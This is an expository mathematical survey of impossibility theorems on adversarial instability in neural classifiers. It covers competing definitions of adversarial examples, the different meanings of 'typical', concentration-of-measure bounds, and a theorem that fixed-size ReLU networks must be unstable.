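# Is Instability in Neural Classifiers Typical or Rare? What the Impossibility Theorems Prove

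## Classifiers, small perturbations and the meanings of "typical"

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of finitely many labels, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a medical scan. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, whose internal settings a computer adjusts until the network labels known examples correctly. Since 2013 researchers have known that such a network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a slightly altered copy that looks identical to a human. This sensitivity is called instability. Mathematicians have proved several impossibility theorems about it that seem at first to conflict. Some seem to imply that every accurate network is unstable, while others allow for stable networks or treat failures as rare. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the words "typical" and "rare", which mean little until someone specifies what they range over.

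### Networks, samples and zero error

A feed-forward network takes a list of $n$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function called the activation. A common activation is the ReLU, $\max(0,s)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activations, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows.

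In a network with a threshold output, the last layer computes one number $s$, and the label is 1 if $s \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The label has to jump somewhere, however smooth the earlier layers are. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) studies networks of this kind.

Suppose a very small network takes as input one number $x$ between 0 and 1. Its single hidden unit computes $\max(0,x)$, which is just $x$, and its last layer subtracts 0.5 to give the score $s$. The threshold then gives label 1 when $x \ge 0.5$ and label 0 otherwise. Multiplying the last layer's weight and bias by 100 leaves every label unchanged but makes the score climb a hundred times as steeply. For this reason, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, reject the score's Lipschitz constant (its greatest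 rate of change) as a measure of a classifier's stability and measure distances between inputs instead.

Inputs and their labels come from a data distribution, a probability law that the learner does not know. The learner sees a finite sample of independent draws. It uses one part, the training data, to choose the weights, and holds back another part, the validation data, to check the result. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing a network with the smallest possible total error on the sample. A network fits its data with zero error when it labels every example in the sample correctly. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) calls a network that does so on its training data an interpolator.

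If a network labels 1,000 fresh validation examples correctly, its error rate on further draws from the same distribution is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not apply to slightly altered inputs, which the distribution may never produce.

### Margin, separation and the size of a change

Suppose the data distribution spreads inputs evenly over two intervals, with label 0 from 0 to 0.4 and label 1 from 0.6 to 1. A threshold classifier gives label 1 to every input at or above some number $t$. Any $t$ with $0.4 < t \le 0.6$ gives zero error on every sample from this distribution.

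The decision boundary is the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the classifier's prediction (*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, 2026). In this example, it is the single point $t$. The margin of an input is its distance to that boundary. A classifier is unstable at an input, at radius $r$, if some change of size at most $r$ alters the predicted label. Class separation is the smallest distance between inputs of different classes, which is 0.2 here.

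With $t = 0.5$, the inputs nearest the boundary, 0.4 and 0.6, both have margin 0.1, and no input is unstable at radius 0.05. With $t = 0.41$, the input 0.4 has margin 0.01, and the inputs from 0.36 to 0.4, which make up 5 per cent of the data, are unstable at radius 0.05. Both classifiers label all the data correctly, and the classes are equally well separated in both cases. Separation therefore makes a stable classifier possible but does not guarantee that an accurate classifier will be stable.

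von Berg and colleagues summarise a classifier by its class stability, the margin averaged over inputs. In the example this average is 0.3 for $t = 0.5$, and it is also 0.3 for $t = 0.41$, because what the lower class loses the upper class gains. An average margin is a useful quantity for theorems, but it can hide a minority of inputs that sit right against the boundary.

When inputs have many coordinates, the size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit on it still allows an attacker to alter every coordinate a little. For inputs made of zeros and ones, researchers usually count the flipped bits, a measure called the Hamming distance.

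The distance from an input to the decision boundary depends on the norm used to measure it. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$, Zhao gives the distance from $x$ to the boundary as $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by the $\ell_2$ norm of $w$ when the change is measured in $\ell_2$, and by the sum of the absolute weights when it is measured in $\ell_\infty$. With 10,000 pixels, every weight equal to 1, and an input for which $w \cdot x + b = 50$, the $\ell_2$ distance is 50/100 = 0.5 and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 50/10,000 = 0.005. Subtracting 0.005 from every pixel attains both distances, so the size of a radius can't be judged without knowing its norm.

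### Three definitions of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. "Wrong" is ambiguous here, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. In what follows, $h$ is the classifier, $c$ is the true labelling, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the altered one.

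- Prediction change: $h(x') \ne h(x)$. The classifier's answer moves, right or wrong.
- Corrupted instance: $h(x') \ne c(x)$. The answer differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: $h(x') \ne c(x')$. The answer differs from the true label of the altered input.

Instability at radius $r$ adds a limit on the size of the change to the first of these definitions. The definitions give different results when, for example, the true label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.50, the classifier switches at 0.52, and inputs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

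| Original | Altered | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.53 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | no | no | yes |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | yes | no | no |

In the top row, the alteration crosses both boundaries, so the classifier is correct both before and after. In the middle row, the true label changes but the classifier's label does not. In the bottom row, the classifier is wrong before the alteration and correct afterward.

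The definitions differ most sharply for a perfect classifier. If $h = c$, no input is an adversarial example in the error-region sense, because the classifier is never wrong. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of the parity function, which reports whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true answer. The true function therefore fails at every input under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions, and a stable classifier for parity would be inaccurate.

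Prediction change can also make a rule look more robust than the error-region definition does. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer 1 only when every bit in some list equals 1, with inputs drawn uniformly. Suppose the learned rule lists 40 bits and the true rule lists only 5. Changing the learned rule's answer takes 20 flips on average, because about half of its 40 bits start at zero. But reaching an input where the two rules disagree takes at most 6 flips on average, because setting the true rule's 5 bits to 1 makes the correct answer 1, while the learned rule almost always still gives 0. The learned rule therefore looks more than three times as robust under prediction change.

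For ordinary images, the three definitions mostly agree. According to Diochnos and colleagues, prediction change and error region coincide when the classifier is right on the original input and small changes don't alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that experimenters usually cannot measure the error-region version, because they lack true labels for most altered inputs.

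Some definitions are stricter. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires that the original and altered inputs have the same true class, and that the classifier label the original correctly but misclassify the altered input. This definition rules out all three rows of the table. It is also the closest to what people mean when they call adversarial examples a defect.

### What "typical" can range over

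"Instability is typical" means that most of something is unstable, or produces instability. At least five things can fill that place.

"Typical" may refer to inputs, meaning that a large share of the data distribution lies within distance $r$ of the decision boundary of one given classifier. Theorems that rest on concentration of measure make claims of this kind. They use the fact that, in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all probability lies close to any set holding at least half of it.

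"Typical" may refer to the perturbations around one input. The question is then how often a random change of size at most $r$ to that input flips the label. Bastounis and colleagues use "typical" in this sense. Around the unstable inputs in their construction, a random small change flips the label with probability at least $1 - 1/2^n$, which exceeds 99.9 per cent at $n = 10$. This is much stronger than instability as defined above, which needs only one change that flips the label.

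"Typical" may describe networks that fit the data. Harel and colleagues call a network typical when they draw it uniformly from all parameter settings that fit the training set perfectly. Their weights take finitely many values, so each of these settings is equally likely. For continuous weights, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) allows any distribution with a density relative to the uniform distribution on the set of perfect fits. Both approaches draw parameters, and many parameter settings compute the same function. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) that this redundancy makes a uniform draw of parameters favour simpler functions.

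Typical outcomes of training may differ from typical networks drawn uniformly from the set of perfect fits. A training algorithm follows a path from its starting point, and it may tend to reach a small part of that set that a uniform draw would almost never hit. Buzaglo and colleagues cite experiments in which randomly drawn fitting networks typically generalised as well as trained ones, but this finding concerns accuracy and implies nothing about margins.

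Finally, "typical" can describe data distributions. The word is weakest here, because "most distributions" has no meaning until someone specifies a probability law over data distributions, and there is no agreed law.

In one toy case, the answer depends on the sense of "typical". The case is adapted from an example in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, in which all the data lie on a line through the origin of a high-dimensional space. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in $n = 10{,}000$ dimensions. Inputs have the form $\lambda u$, with label 1 for $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1 and label 0 for $\lambda$ between −1 and −0.5. The true label depends only on which side of the origin the input lies, measured along $u$. The class separation is 1, which is large. The classifier gives label 1 when $w \cdot x \ge 0$, where $w$ also has length 1. Let $\alpha = w \cdot u$ be the alignment of $w$ with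 $u$. If $\alpha$ is positive, the classifier has zero error on every sample, and the margin of the input $\lambda u$ is $\alpha|\lambda|$.

When $\alpha = 0.01$, the boundary runs almost parallel to the line of data. The classes are a full unit apart, but every input is within 0.01 of the boundary and is therefore unstable at that radius.

If we change an input by a random vector of length 0.02, at least twice its margin, only the component along $w$ affects the classification. In 10,000 dimensions that component is usually about 0.0002, and crossing the boundary takes at least 0.005. The chance of a flip is below one in $10^{100}$, so instability is so rare among random perturbations that no feasible amount of random testing would find it.

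Half of all directions $w$ have positive $\alpha$ and so fit the data. A uniform draw from that half gives $\alpha$ below 0.02 about 95 per cent of the time, so a boundary nearly parallel to $u$ is the usual case. Gradient descent, which lowers the error by repeated small steps, gives a different result if it starts from $w = 0$. Each step adds multiples of training inputs to $w$, and those all lie along $u$. The trained classifier therefore has $\alpha = 1$ after rescaling $w$ to length 1, and every margin is at least 0.5. If training starts from a random $w$ instead, some of the part of $w$ perpendicular to $u$ remains, so the result depends on the starting point.

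### "Distribution-free", and the order of the quantifiers

A theorem that covers every data distribution does not need the missing law over them. A guarantee is distribution-free ("distribution-agnostic" in Bastounis and colleagues' terms) if it assumes nothing about the data distribution beyond independent draws. The standard framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes PAC theory as measuring a learning method by its worst error over all distributions that some classifier in a chosen class can label perfectly.

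A distribution-free guarantee must hold for every distribution, which makes it easy to refute. It fails if, for each learning method, there is a single distribution on which the method does badly, and that distribution may be nothing like the images that cameras record.

The distribution may also change with the sample size. Suppose two labelling rules agree everywhere except on a region of probability $p$. The learner cannot tell them apart until a training example lands in that region, and the chance that none of $n$ examples does is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ fixed at 0.01, this chance is 37 per cent after 100 examples and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. But if the distribution depends on $n$, with $p = 1/n$, the chance stays near 37 per cent as $n$ grows. Any learning method then has an expected error of at least about $0.18/n$ on one of the two rules. The worst-case error therefore shrinks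 only like $1/n$, while for any fixed distribution the error falls exponentially.

Both statements are true, but their quantifiers are in a different order. "For every sample size there exists a hard distribution" is weaker than "there exists a distribution that is hard at every sample size". Bousquet and colleagues object that practice resembles the second setting, because the source of the data stays fixed as the sample grows. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) makes the same distinction in an economic problem, between lower bounds that can use a different worst case for each sample size and those that require a single hard instance for all of them.

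The same swap changes claims about perturbations. In the one-dimensional example with $t = 0.5$, for every input there exists a shift that flips its label. But no single shift flips both 0.4 and 0.6, because 0.4 must move up and 0.6 must move down. A universal perturbation is a single change that flips the label of many inputs, and proving that one exists takes more than proving that each input is unstable.

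The order of "for every" and "there exists" also matters in claims about networks. For every position of the gap between the classes, there is a threshold in the middle of the gap with the best possible margin, but no single threshold works for every position. A learner falls between these cases because it must fix its method before it knows the distribution but can choose the network after seeing a sample. Proving that a stable network exists therefore does not prove that any method can find it. Stable and unstable networks that fit can also both exist, as $t = 0.41$ and $t = 0.5$ showed. Only a theorem that every fitting network is unstable, or that most are under a stated probability law, would show that instability is typical of networks that fit.

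The table sets out the five senses, with the answer that the line of data in 10,000 dimensions gives for each.

| "Typical" among | What the claim says | Answer for the line of data |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Most inputs lie within $r$ of one classifier's boundary | All of them, at $r = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ |
| Perturbations around an input | Most changes of size up to $r$ flip the label | Fewer than one in $10^{100}$, at $r = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ |
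| Networks that fit the data | Most parameter settings with zero training error are unstable | About 95 per cent have every input within 0.02 of the boundary |
| Outcomes of training | Most runs of a given algorithm end in an unstable network | None, for gradient descent from zero |
| Data distributions | Most distributions lead to unstable networks | Undefined without a law over distributions |

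## The case that no classifier can be stable when data are spread out

The most general argument that instability is normal relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and applies to every classifier, not only neural networks. If the data are spread widely enough over such a space, nearly every input lies close to a decision boundary, wherever the classifier puts that boundary. This holds regardless of the architecture, the training method or the amount of data.

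### Why half of a space lies near almost all of it

Take a space with a distance and a probability law $\mu$, and let $A$ be any set that holds at least half the probability. Its expansion $A_\varepsilon$ consists of all points within distance $\varepsilon$ of $A$. The concentration function is the largest probability that such an expansion can leave out:

$$\alpha(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A) \ge 1/2\,\}.$$

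For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\alpha(0.1)$ is 0.4, because expanding the lower half by 0.1 still leaves out everything above 0.6. A space shows concentration of measure when $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ is tiny at distances $\varepsilon$ that are small compared with the typical distance between two random points. Many high-dimensional spaces have this property, but the interval does not.

The sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions is the easiest case. Let $A$ be the half-sphere of points whose first coordinate is at most zero. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so they average $1/n$, and the first coordinate of a random point is usually about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. In 1,000 dimensions that is about 0.03. Almost all of the sphere lies in a thin band around the equator, where the first coordinate is zero, so almost every point on the sphere is in $A$ or a short distance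 from it.

Among all sets with half the sphere's area, including those scattered in fragments, the half-sphere has the smallest expansion, by an isoperimetric inequality. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) combines this inequality with a bound on the half-sphere to show that the expansion of any set with half the area covers at least $1-\sqrt{\pi/8}\,e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the sphere. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 99.6 per cent. By comparison, two random points are usually about 1.57 apart along the surface.

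The cube, in which each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 like the brightness of a pixel, needs a detour through the Gaussian distribution. There, half-spaces have the smallest expansion, so a set with half the Gaussian probability has a $t$-expansion with probability at least $\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Applying $\Phi$ to every coordinate turns a Gaussian vector into a point spread evenly over the cube. The slope of $\Phi$ never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. A step of $\varepsilon$ in the cube thus covers at least as much probability as a step of $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon$ does in the Gaussian space. What remains outside has volume at most

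$$1-\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

This bound does not depend on the dimension, although distances within the cube grow with it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. In a cube of that dimension, two random points are usually about 23 apart, but a step of 2 from any half of the cube is enough to reach almost all of it.

### The bound for a class of inputs

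To turn this into a theorem about classifiers, Shafahi and colleagues give each class $i$ a probability density on the cube and write $U$ for the largest value of that density. The classifier can be any rule that gives each point of the cube one label. Suppose it gives label $i$ to at most half the cube's volume, which must be true of every label except possibly one. Draw an input $x$ from class $i$. With probability at least

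$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

either the classifier mislabels $x$, or some point within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets a label other than $i$. (The printed theorem has $2\pi\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct this slip, and the proof yields $\pi\varepsilon^2$.)

For the proof, let $A$ be the part of the cube where the classifier gives any label other than $i$. Since $A$ has at least half the cube's volume, its expansion leaves out a volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. An input of class $i$ is safe only if it lies in that remainder. The density never exceeds $U$, so the probability of this is at most $U$ times the remainder's volume.

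For $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the probability is at least $1 - 2.8\times10^{-7}$, so fewer than three inputs in ten million are safe. A change of length 2, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, alters each by 0.036, or about nine steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. But a density with $U = 1$ fills the whole cube evenly, so two such classes would overlap completely and no classifier could tell them apart. In a fairer case, each class fills its own half of the cube, which gives $U = 2$, and still fewer than six inputs in ten million are safe.

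The bound is much weaker when the class occupies a smaller region. Suppose each of the 3,072 coordinates covers only half its range, say from 0 to 0.5, and the inputs spread evenly over the resulting box. The box has volume $2^{-3072}$, so $U = 2^{3072}$. The bound rises above zero only when $\pi\varepsilon^2 + \ln(2\pi\varepsilon)$ exceeds $3072\ln 2 \approx 2{,}129$, which first happens at $\varepsilon \approx 26.0$, so the theorem gives no information at smaller radii.

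The cube's diameter is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, so 26 is nearly half of it. No image is further than 27.7 from a uniform mid-grey, so an attacker with a budget of 26 could turn almost any picture grey. The guarantee becomes nearly complete just past the threshold, and at $\varepsilon = 26.1$ the safe share is below two in ten million.

A better proof could not close most of this gap. If a second class fills the opposite box, with every coordinate between 0.5 and 1, a classifier that compares the average brightness with 0.5 labels both classes correctly. Nearly every input then has a margin close to $0.25 \times 55.4 \approx 13.9$, so the classifier is stable at radius 13 on almost all the data, even though the two boxes touch at a corner.

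So high dimension alone does not produce instability, as Shafahi and colleagues prove for one family of images. They enlarge the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset by replacing each pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical ones. The dimension grows by a factor of $b^2$. The change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly $b$, as does the length of the image, so the ratio between them stays the same. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 coordinates, were far easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 coordinates. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to photographs being more spread out, with a lower $U$. However, they could not compute $U$ for either dataset, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later measured image classes so localised that the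 bound is vacuous at realistic attack sizes.

The result also depends on the norm used to measure the change. If the attacker may rewrite a few coordinates completely, a companion theorem replaces the failure term with $2U e^{-k^2/n}$, where $k$ is the number of coordinates changed. With $U = 1$ and $n = 3{,}072$, changing 128 coordinates, about 4 per cent, is enough for 99 per cent of inputs. The guarantee is much weaker in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For example, suppose a classifier uses only the first coordinate and switches class at 0.5. If the attacker may move every coordinate by up to 0.03, only inputs whose first coordinate lies between 0.47 and 0.53 are at risk. These make up 6 per cent of an evenly filled cube, so no theorem that covers every classifier can guarantee a higher share there at this radius.

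### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs do not fill a cube evenly. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) instead assume that a generative model produces the images and that its inputs are spread out. A function $g$ turns a list $z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. The model is smooth if moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the picture by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$.

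Any classifier of pictures also assigns a label to each latent vector $z$, namely the label of the picture $g(z)$. If no label has more than half the probability, Gaussian concentration implies that nearly every latent vector is close to one with a different label, and $g$ turns that short latent step into a small change in the picture. The share of pictures within $\eta$ of a different label is then at least $1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\,e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$, which is 83 per cent at $\eta = 2L$. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures to have the same average length as $z$, about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, a change of length 2 is therefore 20 per cent of a typical picture's length for $d = 100$ and 2 per cent for $d = 10{,}000$.

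This theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it does not depend on true labels. It therefore also applies to people, since a person who sorts pictures into categories is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues accept that either small changes can fool human vision or natural images do not come from smooth generators with many latent dimensions. The assumption also conflicts with well-separated classes. A generator that is smooth in this sense has a connected set of outputs, so classes that together make up that set cannot have a gap between them. Using a different generating function for each class can restore the gap, but Fawzi and colleagues count such a model as non-smooth.

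They also compared the bound with the stability of trained networks, using a generator with 100 latent dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a change of 10 per cent of an image's length is enough to flip the label for at least a quarter of the images. For two ordinary networks, a change of about 0.02 per cent was enough for a quarter of the images, and for a network trained on attacked images, 0.2 per cent was enough. The networks were thus 50 to 500 times less stable than the bound requires them to be. Concentration may limit how stable a classifier can be, but something else must explain why these networks are so much less stable than that limit.

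### Classifiers that make some errors

The results for the cube and the smooth generator are open to an objection. If every point of an evenly filled cube has a true label, the theorem also applies to the true labelling. Most inputs then lie near a point where the true class changes, and a classifier that changes its answer there may be correct, as with the parity function. The error-region definition avoids this problem, but theorems that use it apply only to classifiers that make errors.

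In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in $n$ dimensions. They prove that, for any classifier with accuracy $p \ge 1/2$ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point there to the nearest misclassified point is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. For 99 per cent accuracy in 500 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires reducing the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

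In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and then made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search by repeated gradient steps still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The search stayed on the sphere, so the true label did not change. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Across 60 further networks of three designs, the measured distance was close to the theoretical maximum whenever the error rate was large enough to estimate.

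A stable classifier for the spheres is still possible. A rule that measures the length of the input and switches at 1.15 makes no errors and has a margin of 0.15 everywhere. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, with squaring in place of the ReLU, which learned a perfect solution from unlimited fresh data. When trained on a million examples, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary cut into the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier for the spheres that needs only a modest amount of data and is near-perfect even under attack. Instability on this dataset follows from a small remaining error rate and disappears when that error is eliminated.

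For real digits, the link between error rate and distance to the nearest error is looser. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST that holds 1 per cent of the probability and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For a trained network with a 0.7 per cent error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier about five times as stable at a similar error rate.

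*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to every concentrated space. Let $E$ be the region where the classifier is wrong, suppose $E$ has probability 1 per cent, and choose a distance $b$ at which the concentration function is below 1 per cent. Expanding $E$ by $b$ must then cover at least half the probability. If it covered less, the points outside the expansion would hold more than half, so expanding them by $b$ would leave out less than 1 per cent and would have to reach into $E$. That is impossible, because those points are all more than $b$ away from $E$. Expanding by $b$ a second time therefore covers more than 99 per cent of the probability.

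The main examples are normal Lévy families. In these spaces, when typical distances are of order $n$, the concentration function falls at least as fast as $k_1e^{-k_2b^2/n}$ for constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. A change of order $\sqrt{n}$ then moves most inputs into the error region. The sphere, the Gaussian distribution and the cube qualify with suitable scaling, as does every distribution with independent coordinates if distance is the number of coordinates that differ.

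The required change depends only weakly on the error rate. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube in 10,000 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of them, changing at most 304 coordinates moves 99 per cent of inputs into the error region. This follows from an inequality that Shafahi and colleagues derive in an appendix. If the error rate falls to one in a million, the bound rises only to 415. The result assumes that the coordinates are independent, which is a strong assumption for pictures because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

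Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, places the condition on each class separately. The condition, Talagrand's transport inequality, bounds the distance $W_2$ that probability must travel to turn the class distribution $\mu$ into any other distribution $\nu$:

$$W_2(\nu,\mu) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)},$$

where KL, the relative entropy, measures how much $\nu$ differs from $\mu$. A Gaussian class with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction satisfies it, as does the uniform distribution on a sphere, and smooth maps of such distributions satisfy it with a suitably adjusted $\sigma$. (Isoperimetric conditions of this type return as assumptions in theorems about network size.)

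If the classifier errs on a share $q$ of the class, the critical radius is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)}$. Beyond that radius, the share of the class still classified correctly under attack falls off like a Gaussian tail. For $q = 1$ per cent the critical radius is $3.03\sigma$, and at twice that radius at most 1 per cent of the class is still classified correctly. These perturbations are small compared with the distance between two random members of a Gaussian class in 3,072 dimensions, which is usually about $78\sigma$. Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition.

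Dohmatob also gives a version for changes to every feature at once, in which the critical size is divided by the square root of the number of features. This version does not hold for every classifier. Suppose the class is a standard Gaussian and the classifier errs exactly when the first feature exceeds 2.33, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A typical member of the class then needs a change of about 2.33 in that feature to be misclassified, however many other features there are.

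### Every classifier, most inputs, some distributions

The five results differ in which classifiers they cover and in what counts as a successful attack.

| Result | Data | Classifiers | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a sphere or cube | Any, for a class whose label takes at most half the volume | Corrupted instance |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator | Any, if no label takes more than half the probability | Prediction change |
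| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Any that errs on the inner sphere | Error region |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Any with a non-negligible error rate | Error region |
| Dohmatob | Classes that satisfy Talagrand's inequality | Any that errs on the class | Corrupted instance |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list the first result under prediction change instead. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier classifies the original input correctly, and misclassified inputs count as failures in the theorem.

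In each result, for every distribution of the stated kind and every classifier in the third column, most inputs have some small change that succeeds. (Gilmer and colleagues bound an average distance, which implies a similar statement about most inputs.) Because "every classifier" includes every network that fits the data, no architecture or training method avoids this when the conditions hold. The three results that require errors do not apply to a perfectly accurate classifier, but making no errors on a validation set does not establish perfect accuracy.

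"Most" refers to inputs, and the change may differ from one input to the next. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a single change to a given picture can usually flip the outputs of two accurate classifiers at once. A universal perturbation would have to work across many pictures, but this result covers only one picture at a time.

Random changes are far less effective, as they were for the line of data. One example is the classifier that compares average brightness with 0.5 on the evenly filled cube with 3,072 coordinates. By the theorem, a change of length 2 can flip nearly every input, but a change of that length in a random direction flips the label only about 4 per cent of the time. Shafahi and colleagues list the difficulty of finding the right direction as a possible protection, along with letting the classifier answer "don't know". For distributions with independent coordinates, *Computational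 Concentration of Measure* (2019) removes much of that difficulty by giving attacks that run in polynomial time whenever the initial error rate is not negligible.

The quantifier over distributions is the weakest of the three. Each theorem proves instability for every distribution in a particular family, but none includes a probability law under which that family would make up most distributions. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that natural spaces are more likely to be Lévy families than not, but leave open whether the space of real images is concentrated.

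## The case that a network of fixed size must be unstable

No stable classifier exists where the conditions of the concentration theorems hold. A different argument applies to data that do allow a stable classifier, and attributes the failure to the size of the network. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that a network whose dimensions stay fixed while the sample grows ends up either inaccurate or unstable, although a larger network would be both accurate and stable on the same data. They stated this result for neural networks in general in the 2021 abstract, but their proof covers ReLU networks, and they narrowed the claim to those in the journal version (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025).

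### What the theorem states

Fix an input dimension $d \ge 2$. The theorem (number 2.2 in the paper) provides an uncountable collection of true labellings $f$ of the cube. For each of these labellings, each norm and each $\varepsilon > 0$, it provides an uncountable family of data distributions. Now choose any distribution in the family, any hidden layers with widths $N_1, \dots, N_{L-1}$, any failure probability $\mathrm{p}$ and any positive whole numbers $q$, $r$ and $s$. Draw $r$ training examples and $s$ validation examples, and suppose that

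$$r+s \;\ge\; C\,\max\Big\{\mathrm{p}^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\},$$

where $C$ is the same constant in every case. With probability above $1-\mathrm{p}$, three things then hold together.

1. Some network with these dimensions minimises the training cost and labels all the training and validation data correctly.
2. For every network with these dimensions, there are at least $q$ data points and a single change $\eta$, smaller than $\varepsilon$ and confined to at most two coordinates, such that at each $x+\eta$ the network's output differs from the true label by at least 1/2.
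3. Another network, with different dimensions, gives the true label everywhere within $\ell_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the data, provided $\varepsilon$ is at most $(C\max(r,s)/\mathrm{p})^{-4}$.

The change $\eta$ in the second statement does not alter the true label, so if the network labels all the data correctly, the $q$ points are adversarial examples under every definition in use. Because one $\eta$ works for all of them, it is also a universal perturbation, which the concentration theorems did not provide.

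The order of the quantifiers makes this result unusually strong. The distribution depends on $\varepsilon$ but is chosen before the architecture and the sample size, so the result holds for every architecture with the same distribution once the sample is large enough. Bousquet and colleagues' complaint about hard distributions that change with the sample size therefore does not apply. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić contrast their result with the no-free-lunch theorem, in which one learning method fails on one labelling and one distribution.

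### Labels that alternate along a line

The construction needs only two coordinates. In one member of the family, the $k$-th data point has first coordinate $1/(k+\tfrac12)$, and its label is 1 if $k$ is even and 0 if $k$ is odd. The true labelling depends on the first coordinate alone and switches at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The second coordinate is a tiny number $\delta$ when the label is 1 and zero when the label is 0, so the label can also be read from the second coordinate alone.

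| $k$ | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | $\delta$ | 1 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | $\delta$ | 1 |

A very small network can exploit this by ignoring the first coordinate, dividing the second by $\delta$ and passing the result on through one unit per layer. Its output is exactly 1 or 0 and is correct on every point the distribution can produce, which proves the first statement. But at any of these points, a change of size $\delta$ to the second coordinate flips the output.

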